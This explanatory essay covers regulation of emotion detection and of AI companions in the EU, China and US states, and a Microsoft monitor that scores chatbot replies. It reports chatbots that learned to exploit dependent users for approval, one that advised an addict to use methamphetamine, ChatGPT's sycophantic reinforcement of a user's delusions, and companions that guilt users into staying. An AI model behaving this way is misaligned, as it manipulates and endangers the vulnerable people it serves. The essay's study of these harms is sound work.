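The medical exception covers therapeutic uses, for which the system must be a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. One of the Commission's examples is a system that helps an employee with autism understand colleagues' emotions. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer may therefore measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if a lapse in concentration would put people at risk.

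Even then, the employer must limit how long it uses the system and on how many people, and check whether a less intrusive method would work. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first. The employer may not use the data for anything else, such as judging the chemical worker's performance. This strict purpose limitation avoids the difficulty in the Crisis Text Line case, where almost any use of the data could pass as helping people in crisis.

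The Act makes no exception for consent. An employee who would welcome monitoring for burnout can't make it lawful by consenting, so a court doesn't need to ask whether the consent was freely given, as the English courts did about RTM.

### Why the law singles out work and school

The Act's preamble gives unequal power as a reason for the ban. Workers and students depend on the people who would be watching them, and someone who refused a camera could lose a job or a place on a course. The preamble also states that emotion recognition may intrude on people's rights, which the European Commission links to privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. It expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, and warns that they can discriminate because people in different cultures express emotions differently.

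The scientific concern alone cannot explain the ban's scope. A camera that misreads an employee's face will misread a customer's face just as often, yet the ban protects only the employee. Unequal power explains the difference better. It would also remain a good reason for the ban if the technology improved, since an employer would learn more about its staff from an accurate detector than from a poor one.

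### How well computers can read emotions

The computer scientist Rosalind Picard coined the term "affective computing" and, in her 1997 book of that name, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Her definition covers both detecting emotions and changing them. Some of the work has been protective, and the Commission's guidelines cite a 2007 paper on affective computing and autism, which she wrote with Rana el Kaliouby and Simon Baron-Cohen, as an example of the benefits.

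The best-known challenge to reading emotions from faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They examined the common view that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. They agreed that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they found the link unreliable, because people often express anger in other ways, and not specific, because people also scowl when concentrating or confused. They also found too little evidence about how far the results generalise across cultures and situations. The AI Act's preamble lists the same three shortcomings in nearly the same words.

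An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an office worker is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 30% of angry moments, and scowls in 5% of other moments. A camera that detects every scowl perfectly and reports it as anger will miss 70% of the anger. The formula used earlier for suicide alerts gives the share of its reports that are right:

p = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.24

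About three in four reports of anger would be false even though the system had identified the worker's expression correctly, so better image recognition would not fix the problem.

The review was about faces, so it is only indirect evidence about other signals. Voices are similarly ambiguous, since people speak loudly when they are angry, excited or on a bad phone line. A system that combines face, voice and words has more evidence, and text helps because people sometimes write down how they feel. But if the developers trained the system on observers' opinions, as Facebook and Crisis Text Line did, it will reproduce any mistakes the observers shared.

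The European Commission repeated its doubts about reliability in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026. This shows that the official view has not changed, but it is not a new measurement of how accurate current systems are.

### Why text and most consumer products fall outside the ban

The European Commission applies the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, a requirement it takes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. It therefore says that inferring emotions from the content of written text falls outside the ban, while inferring them from the way someone types falls inside it. An employer could scan staff messages for signs of despair without breaching Article 5(1)(f), but could not look for those signs in the speed and rhythm of the typing.

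This leaves out most of the detectors described so far, which work from posts, messages or bets. For example, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover a chatbot that infers from a typed message that its user is lonely. Other laws, such as data-protection law, still apply to these detectors.

Even the meaning of "biometric" is disputed. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits the term to data that can identify a particular person. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission applies this broader definition. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court interpreted it that way, the ban would not cover many systems that read a face or voice but cannot identify the person.

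The ban does not cover consumer products, even when they use biometric data. A shop may adjust its advertising to the emotion in a customer's voice, and a billboard may respond to the faces in front of it, provided they comply with other laws. The Act classes these systems as "high-risk", so their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

The European Commission's draft guidelines apply the high-risk label to a smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to tell its wearer that they seem sad and suggest ways to feel better, even if only the wearer sees the result. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* expects the example to cause debate among wearable makers. An AI companion could also be high-risk if its makers intend it to read emotions from voice or video calls, but companions that use only language are not specifically on the high-risk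 list. A watch that privately warns its wearer about stress could therefore face stricter rules than a companion app that detects distress in a user's messages and pleads with them to stay.

### Whether the bans on manipulation protect distressed users

Two other bans in Article 5 apply to consumer apps and do not depend on biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. According to the European Commission, a regulator has to establish that

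- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done, or are meant to have that effect;
- this behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

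The Commission counts as manipulation both hidden influence and techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so Zaire's knowledge of why she was seeing advertisements for baby products would not rule out manipulation. The manipulation does not have to be intentional. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because they get good ratings in training, which is how the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to encourage harmful behaviour. A provider has a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

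Regulators normally consider how a technique affects the average person in the group it targets. The Commission allows them to look at particular individuals instead when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for a chatbot that behaves well with 98% of its users, because its effect on the average user could look harmless.

Significant harm is harder to show. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Short-lived, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. A plea that keeps someone on a companion app for another 80 seconds would probably not qualify alone, but the same plea every night for a year might if it contributed to a dependence that damaged the person's health. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes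 its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

Another of its examples is a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to overexercise dangerously, even if the provider didn't intend this. By the same reasoning, a real chatbot would probably break the law if it told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine, as the simulated therapist told Pedro, unless its provider had taken adequate precautions.

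Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system reduced the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The ban covers children and people with long-term mental impairments, and potentially people who are temporarily unemployed or deeply in debt. It does not cover loneliness, which the Commission regards as something anyone may experience, although exploiting loneliness can still break the ban on manipulation.

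This leaves many distressed users with only Article 5(1)(a) to rely on. A woman who cannot sleep after her divorce does not have a disability merely because she is unhappy. If an app uses her messages to choose the best night to sell her an overpriced subscription, a regulator would have to show manipulation and significant harm, and losing the price of a subscription is unlikely to count as significant. The same app might breach Article 5(1)(b) if it sold expensive, useless treatments to people with severe depression. The guidelines give a similar example of an emotion recognition system that helps people with mental disabilities in their daily lives but also steers them towards products with unrealistic promises about mental health.

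### Current dates and enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, anyone using an emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission says people increasingly encounter these systems without knowing it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a standard icon can serve as notice if people will recognise it, but giving notice does not make a banned use lawful. This duty uses the same definition of emotion recognition as the other emotion rules, so it would not have required OpenAI to tell users that its router had responded to a typed message.

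The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Until then, a company can sell a mood-reading watch without meeting these duties. However, users of the system must already give notice, and the bans in Article 5 apply in full.

| Rule on emotion recognition | Applies from |
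|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for permitted systems | 2 December 2027 |

Breaking an Article 5 ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for the bans on sexual deepfakes added to the article in December 2026. No fine for emotion recognition under the Act seems to have been made public yet. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

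Regulators had already acted against emotion recognition under the GDPR. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the regulation by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of employees and customers. It ordered the bank to stop, and said the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same reasoning in the AI Act's ban. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, which suggests that the GDPR could also restrict an employer who infers emotions from staff messages.

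### Whether the ban blocks useful help

One objection to the ban is that it stops employers and schools from noticing people who need help. The European Commission lists detecting depression and preventing suicide among the uses of emotion recognition. It also cites a 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* article in which backers of workplace brain-scanning say it will make workers happier and more productive. Voluntary services are most likely to miss people who hide their distress from colleagues or fail to recognise it. China, California and New York, by contrast, require some chatbots to detect distress.

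The Commission replies in part that monitoring can itself do harm. Continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work, so a system meant to prevent burnout could contribute to it. An employer who learns that someone may be depressed also has a reason to pass them over for promotion, and the employee might never find out why. Sky Betting faced a similar conflict when its best customers were also the ones most at risk. But a gambler can close his account more easily than most people can leave a job.

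Employers and schools can also help people without emotion recognition, by offering confidential counselling, reducing workloads or asking people how they are. An employee can still buy a mood-monitoring watch and keep the results private. Clinicians may use emotion recognition when they examine patients, because the ban concerns monitoring workers and students.

These alternatives answer the objection well for burnout, which usually develops slowly enough for people to ask for help, but less well for a student who has told nobody that he plans to kill himself. The safety exception covers protecting life, so it might permit a system designed only for such emergencies. However, the guidelines give no example of one, and a school would have to show that the system was strictly necessary. That would be difficult if the detector were as unreliable as the research on faces suggests. If a much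 more reliable detector appeared, the lives it could save would have to be weighed against the harm of watching every student's face.

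## Laws that require chatbots to detect distress: China, California and New York

The EU forbids employers and schools from reading people's emotions, but China and several American states require some chatbots to look for signs of distress. China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, require chatbots to notice users' emotional state and forbid them from manipulating it. New York and California require operators to respond to talk of suicide, but their chatbot laws don't limit how else operators use what they find.

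### What Chinese providers must do

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with four other departments on 10 April 2026. They cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or support. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless these also do this. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

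Article 13 sets two levels of response, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). If a provider finds that a user has developed extreme emotions, it must promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must also offer assistance and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The second level also applies to major financial losses, so if a man tells his AI companion that he has gambled away his savings, the provider could call his wife.

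Providers must collect information such as the user's age and emergency contact at registration. Unlike OpenAI's Trusted Contact, Article 13 offers no way to opt out and requires no warning before the alert. It requires providers to protect users' privacy while identifying risks, but does not specify how to reconcile that with calling a relative.

Under Article 18, a provider that notices signs of dependence or addiction must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that the conversation is AI-generated. It must also remind every user about the time after two hours of continuous use, which requires measuring only the length of use.

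### What changed after the draft

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China opened to public comment in December 2025 contained a more explicit duty to monitor people (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Several other provisions changed.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service | Identify safety risks to users, and respond to extreme emotions and signs of dependence |
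| A user states an intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Replies to high-risk users | Templates written in advance | No templates required |
| Training AI models on chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
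| A user presents a major safety risk | Restrict or suspend the user's access and report to the authorities | No equivalent; the provider must restrict or suspend a risky service |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Fines | None beyond those in other laws | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The change to the detection duty is smaller than it looks, because a provider can't soothe extreme emotions or warn about dependence without some way of noticing them. It must also tell regulators how it identifies users in extreme situations, so it could hardly comply without trying to identify them.

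The regulators do not seem to have explained the changes. Geopolitechs reads them as pragmatic, since they keep the draft's aims but give companies more flexibility. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) had predicted that the rule on training data would be softened or removed. Almost all the companies train their models on users' conversations, and having to ask each user for consent would have seriously harmed their business. That is a plausible reason for the change, but the correct prediction doesn't prove it.

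Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, had objected to the human takeover because the sudden arrival of another person in a sensitive conversation the user had thought was private could make matters worse. Singer and Sheehan, who report his objection, add that a takeover would be logistically complicated. If an app had 10 million weekly users and 0.15% of them expressed suicidal plans, the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, that would be 15,000 people a week. Spending half an hour with each would require about 45 trained people on duty at all times. A large company could afford this, but even a small one would need somebody available day and night.

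Daum mainly objects to the surprise. A chatbot that first asked whether the user wanted to talk to a person would avoid most of the problem, and people who text Crisis Text Line already expect a human to answer. The final rules no longer bring in a stranger, but they keep the call to a relative or other contact, which may be just as unexpected. The call could also do more lasting damage, because the user still has to deal with that person afterwards.

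### What the bans on manipulation cover

Article 8 forbids providers from harming users' lawful rights and interests by leading them into unreasonable decisions through emotional manipulation or similar means. Like Noggle's account of manipulation, the rule focuses on the user's mistake and doesn't require the influence to be hidden. The draft was broader in that it banned inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" without requiring harm to the user's rights.

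The same article bans excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships. Article 10 also prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Most of the rules discussed so far limit what a company may detect, disclose or do, but Article 10 limits the objective itself, the *U* in the earlier formula. It therefore addresses the change of objective that can turn a safeguard into a sales tool.

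Its weakness is that companies rarely write down "dependence" as a goal. Dependence can follow from the goals they do write down, such as "retention" or "user satisfaction", without anyone intending it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, chatbots rewarded for approval learned to exploit dependent users. Article 8 should cover some of these cases because its wording on dependence doesn't mention intent, but a regulator would have to notice the pattern first.

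Article 19 is much easier to check. When a user asks to leave by button, voice command or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the interaction to keep them there. A companion that responds to a request to quit with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would apparently break this rule, however friendly its tone. But if a user who has been talking about suicide types "goodbye", Article 13 also applies, and the Measures don't specify whether helping the user or letting them leave comes first. Most providers would presumably try to help first.

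Article 16 prohibits providers from giving chat data to third parties without the user's express consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Providers also need separate consent before training models on chats that contain sensitive personal information, and they must let users copy and delete their chat history. These rules would restrict an arrangement like the one between Crisis Text Line and Loris, but they don't directly restrict how a provider uses its estimates of users' emotional states internally. If an app detected that a user was lonely on Sunday evenings and offered her a discounted subscription at those times, a regulator would have to rely on the bans on manipulation or on another law.

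### Who checks, and what the state can see

Providers must assess the safety of their own services and send the assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service, when new technology changes it substantially, or when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The regulator reviews these assessments on paper each year and can inspect a provider's premises if it thinks this is necessary. App stores must check that an app's provider has completed the assessment, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

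The assessment covers monitoring more thoroughly than manipulation. Article 23 lists the identification of users in extreme situations, the emergency response, training data, the number and ages of users, and how long they stay. It doesn't list emotional manipulation, the goals of the service or whether the service makes it hard to leave. The draft would have required providers to report how they carried out Articles 8 to 20, including its ban on designing for addiction and its rule on leaving. The final list ends with a catch-all for other important matters, and figures on time spent could alert an inspector to a problem. Still, a provider could complete every named item without explaining how it decides when its chatbot should plead with a user to stay.

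The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000). If the violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Where another law sets its own penalty, that penalty applies. Regulators can also stop new registrations or order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat to a popular app than the fine.

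The state could obtain the conversations in several ways. Providers must keep network logs and give "necessary support and assistance" to lawful inspections, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is one of the departments that issued the Measures. The ban on sharing chats doesn't apply where another law provides otherwise, so it doesn't protect them if the police have a legal power to demand them. Providers must also prevent content that incites subversion or contradicts "core socialist values", which gives them a reason to monitor the same conversations for political content. Dropping the duty to report risky users therefore improved privacy, although the Measures still let providers report someone voluntarily when the law allows it.

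Chinese scholars disagree more about how far to go in monitoring users than about whether to do it. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), warned that AI can identify people's emotional vulnerabilities and use these to influence them implicitly. But she also thought providers inevitably have to pay attention to users' condition, and that the limits of acceptable intervention still need defining. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose that it also cover people's mental condition. This could protect a depressed 40-year-old, who currently gets none of the extra safeguards for minors and older people. It could also require providers to keep a more lasting record of which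 users are unwell.

Technical standards may settle which chatbots the rules cover. According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who sits on the relevant standards committee, proposed three tests for an "emotional interaction" while the Measures were still in draft. The tests are whether emotion recognition is switched on, whether its results affect the system's replies, and whether the system shows a structured empathetic style. A system that met any two would qualify. But a chatbot without emotion recognition would fail the first two tests however affectionate it was, so a provider could avoid the duty to protect distressed users by leaving emotion recognition off.

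### What New York and California require

American legislators have relied more on disclosure and lawsuits. The table covers five state laws, two of which start on 1 January 2027.

| State | In force | What the operator must detect | What it must publish or report | Who can enforce the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | The state, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
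| New York | November 2025 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Nothing | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California | January 2026 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Its protocol, and the yearly number of referrals from July 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Washington | January 2027 | The same, including eating disorders | Its protocol and the yearly number of referrals | Individuals, through the state's Consumer Protection Act |
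| Oregon | January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts and intent | Its protocol and the yearly number of referrals | Anyone injured by a violation |

New York's law requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours while it continues. The state can seek penalties of $15,000 a day, so the penalty for one day is about as much as the largest Chinese fine for a violation that has harmed nobody. The penalties go into a suicide prevention fund.

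AGORA's full text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. Unlike the EU's definition, this one includes the content of text. But New York uses the term only to help define a companion and sets no rules for the algorithms. To count as a companion, a system must also remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a personal dialogue. An operator that removed the unprompted questions might escape the whole law, including the duty to respond to a suicidal user.

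California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break.

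From July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous year and what protocols they follow. The reports must not contain personal information. They will be of little use for judging how well the detectors work, because a rise in referrals could result from more users in trouble, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms. Facebook's counts of wellness checks are ambiguous in the same way.

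According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often users or chatbots raised suicidal thoughts, and to undergo regular third-party audits. The public could then have compared the number of times suicidal thoughts came up with the number of referrals. That version would also have required operators to prevent engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The final law includes neither the audits nor the rule against manipulative engagement strategies. It also doesn't limit the use of the data for other purposes, although other laws still apply.

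People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This lets families act without waiting for a regulator, but only over duties the law imposes. The parents of a suicidal user could sue if the operator had no protocol and this led to injury. But SB 243 doesn't forbid a companion chatbot from making a woman feel too guilty to log off, so she could not sue under it for that.

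*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and traces the difference to two views of the user. The American laws let people choose how close they get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship. The Chinese approach is more paternalistic. But the New York and California laws protect a user's freedom to choose only if the chatbot isn't manipulating that choice, and neither law checks for manipulation.

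### Washington and Oregon's bans on manipulating minors

Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026 that go further for minors. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), both require operators to take reasonable measures against certain ways of prolonging use. Washington's list includes excessive praise meant to create attachment, encouraging a minor to keep secrets from parents, and presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship. Oregon bans giving rewards on a variable schedule, as slot machines do, to maximise engagement.

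Oregon and Washington also bar companion chatbots from answering a minor's goodbye with simulated distress or guilt. But the most effective line in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment appealed to curiosity. Oregon's wording on goodbyes covers distress, loneliness, abandonment, guilt and sympathy but not curiosity, so that line might be lawful there. Washington's ban on statements designed to discourage breaks is more likely to cover it. China's rule on leaving applies whichever emotion the chatbot appeals to, and it protects adults as well.

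Oregon's and Washington's detection duties protect users of all ages. Oregon requires clinical best practices for helping someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but doesn't specify what more the companion should do. Washington also covers eating disorders, which Gluck notes will be hard to apply because operators must distinguish harmful talk from ordinary talk about health. An earlier text of Washington's bill, the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists emotional recognition algorithms among the features that let companions imitate empathy and intimacy. The legislature thus saw reading emotions as part of the danger, but still required operators to detect at least some of them.

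### Utah's limits on advertising

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) restricts what the supplier of a mental-health chatbot may do with what users tell it, but does not require the chatbot to detect distress. The supplier may not sell or share a user's messages or identifiable health information with third parties. But it can pass health information to a doctor with the user's consent, to a health plan at the user's request, or to a contractor that needs it to run the chatbot and follows federal health-privacy rules.

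Utah also bars the supplier from using what someone types to decide which product to advertise to them or to customise how an advertisement appears. This closes much of the gap that the FTC's order against BetterHelp left for marketing based on a company's own records. The ban still applies after the conversation in which the user disclosed the information. If the woman who told a chatbot about her divorce on Monday had been using a mental-health chatbot in Utah, the supplier couldn't have used that message to choose her advertisements on Tuesday.

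Utah's advertising rule makes an exception for advertisements for the chatbot itself. A supplier may use a person's messages to decide whether to show her such an advertisement, but not to tailor how it is presented. The rule therefore appears to allow a supplier to offer her a paid upgrade on the night she sounds most desperate, though a court might find another way to stop this.

The law also covers few of the services described so far. It applies only to generative AI that holds therapist-like conversations and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition. A romantic companion would often fall outside this definition even if its users confide in it every night. So would software that only analyses people's answers to match them with a human therapist, which is how BetterHelp used its questionnaire.

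## A Microsoft proposal to monitor the chatbot's answers instead of the user

China, California and New York require chatbot operators to look for distress in what users write. EmoGuard looks for both distress and mistaken beliefs in the user. Researchers at Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, have proposed monitoring the chatbot's replies instead. Their monitor, described in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scores the replies for eight risky behaviours and never estimates how the user feels.

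The reasons for monitoring the chatbot's answers instead of the user are partly practical. Whether a chatbot harms someone psychologically depends on that person's circumstances, and the harm may take many conversations to appear, so a company's logs rarely contain enough information to detect it. But the company can see every reply and change how its chatbot behaves.

### The eight behaviours

| Behaviour | Example that counts | Example that doesn't count |
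|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Claiming to want to go on existing | Summarising what philosophers think about machine consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling a childhood | Telling a story that is clearly an illustration |
| Claiming a physical body | Claiming to sit next to the user | Describing the hardware the model runs on |
| Claiming emotions | Telling the user it misses them | "I'm happy to help" |
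| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging the user to replace human company | Claiming to be better than friends | Mentioning that a chatbot can add to other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising never to question the user's decisions | Supporting the user once |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to track someone secretly | Giving general advice about the user's own accounts |

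Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and that they could define narrowly and detect in a single reply. They do not claim the list is complete. It would probably miss the promise of "one more thing" from De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, because the promise appeals to the user's curiosity rather than the chatbot's needs.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), another method for testing chatbots, also measures behaviours that can precede harm. Its developers asked more than 30 psychologists which patterns worried them most. The developers acknowledge that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

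### How the detector works

The researchers wrote a definition of each behaviour, with exceptions and examples. They then used software to turn each definition into 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour. They sent these to several commercial chatbots and collected 47,062 replies.

A judge model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.4.2, checked each reply for all eight behaviours. It ran each check three times, and the majority answer became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels marked a behaviour as present. One person also labelled 644 of the replies for some of the behaviours and agreed with the judge 92.4% of the time.

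Asking a large model eight questions about every reply would be expensive, so the final detector has two stages. The first converts the reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier for each behaviour calculates a score from them. The researchers set the thresholds low enough for this stage to catch at least 90% of the risky replies in a human-labelled set. The large model then judges only the likely cases, and the detector flags a behaviour only if both stages detect it.

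Akpinar and colleagues tested this on human-labelled replies they had held back. Precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.86. Recall, the share of risky replies that the detector caught, was 0.76. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the eight behaviours, the detector's F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the judge alone and 0.74 for the simple classifiers alone. All the detectors were worst at recognising claims of emotion, with F1 between 0.53 and 0.58. One person supplied all the human labels, so the scores measure agreement with that person. Risky behaviour was also far more common in the test replies than in ordinary chats, so a larger share of flags could be wrong in everyday use, as with suicide alerts.

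### What it found in real conversations

The researchers then ran the detector on three collections of real chats. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) draws on private conversations shared by people whose chats showed signs of delusion. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, 2026) contains 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. WildChat is a large, general collection of conversations with older OpenAI models.

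| Conversations | Replies scored | Replies flagged | Share of flags that were right, by hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DelusionEval*, public examples | 177 | – | 97% |
| *DelusionEval*, restricted release | 6,237 | 14.9% | – |
| Replika chats | 7,637 | – | 76% |
| WildChat | 10,066 | 1.5% | – |

On WildChat, the first stage reduced the judge's work by 97.1%, from about 80,500 questions (one for every behaviour in every reply) to about 2,300. However, the detector flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. This is puzzling because the detector flags a reply only if the judge agrees, so it should not flag more than the judge does alone. The judge's answers vary a little from one run to the next, but that seems unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

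The Replika chats exposed a gap in the training data. The researchers had left out requests for role-play, which are common in companion apps. The judge alone found claims of a physical body in 26.7% of Replika's replies, mostly in stage directions such as a character taking the user's hand. It is unclear whether these should count, because a user may treat them as fiction or may come to depend on them.

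In the *DelusionEval* chats, the flags came in clusters. The researchers measured this with a ratio called lift:

lift = P(flag on the next reply | flag on this one) / P(flag on any reply)

A lift of one would mean a flag on one reply did not help predict a flag on the next. The lift was about 3.6 for claims of emotion and 7.3 for reinforcing attachment. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that adding up flags over a conversation provides information that single replies don't. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that one risky reply causes the next. If a few conversations had many flags and most had none, lift would be high even if the flags fell at random within each conversation.

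### What a company could still misuse

A company using this detector would know that its chatbot had claimed to miss a user, but would have no estimate of whether that user was lonely. It therefore couldn't use the detector's results to target promotional offers at distressed users. The detector needs only the chatbot's reply, so the company can score it without analysing the user's messages.

A company could still do damage by changing the objective. It could use the attachment score as a reward and train its chatbot to produce more of the replies that the detector is meant to discourage. The training would affect all users rather than single out vulnerable ones. This might still benefit the company, because the farewell lines that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people chatting without targeting anyone in particular.

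The scores could also become a profile of the user if the company added them up by account. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so they reveal something about the user. At the rates in the table, about 15 of every 100 replies to someone like the *DelusionEval* participants would be flagged, compared with one or two for a typical WildChat user.

The case of Allan Brooks shows how much such totals can reveal. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, used OpenAI's safety classifiers to analyse the transcripts, which run to over a million words. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. OpenAI could have noticed the problem from the replies alone, but a seller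 with the same two percentages could guess that Brooks was unusually easy to flatter.

Akpinar and colleagues give four pieces of advice on privacy and misuse:

- score the chatbot's replies, not the users;
- test the detector on synthetic or outside data, so that staff don't routinely read customers' chats;
- encrypt the results, restrict access to them and delete them when the monitoring no longer needs them;
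- do not treat flags as evidence that a user has come to harm, or use them to judge particular users or conversations.

The last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the system's purpose, which is to follow risk over time. The system has to link the replies in a conversation to find clusters, and link a person's conversations to follow them for months. A company could link replies within a conversation, add the result to a total for that version of the chatbot, and then delete the link. It would miss harm that builds up over many chats, but it would have no lasting record of anyone.

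### Replies that harm only some users

The main objection to the proposal is that a reply that is harmless to one person can harm another. Telling someone that they surely locked the front door is kind, but for a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) it can feed a cycle of doubt and reassurance. None of the eight behaviours covers this kind of reassurance.

The best-known evidence for this objection is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It describes "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which supportive replies gradually strengthen the thinking behind a user's illness. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 7 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. One of the senior researchers works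 for Microsoft, which partly funded the study.

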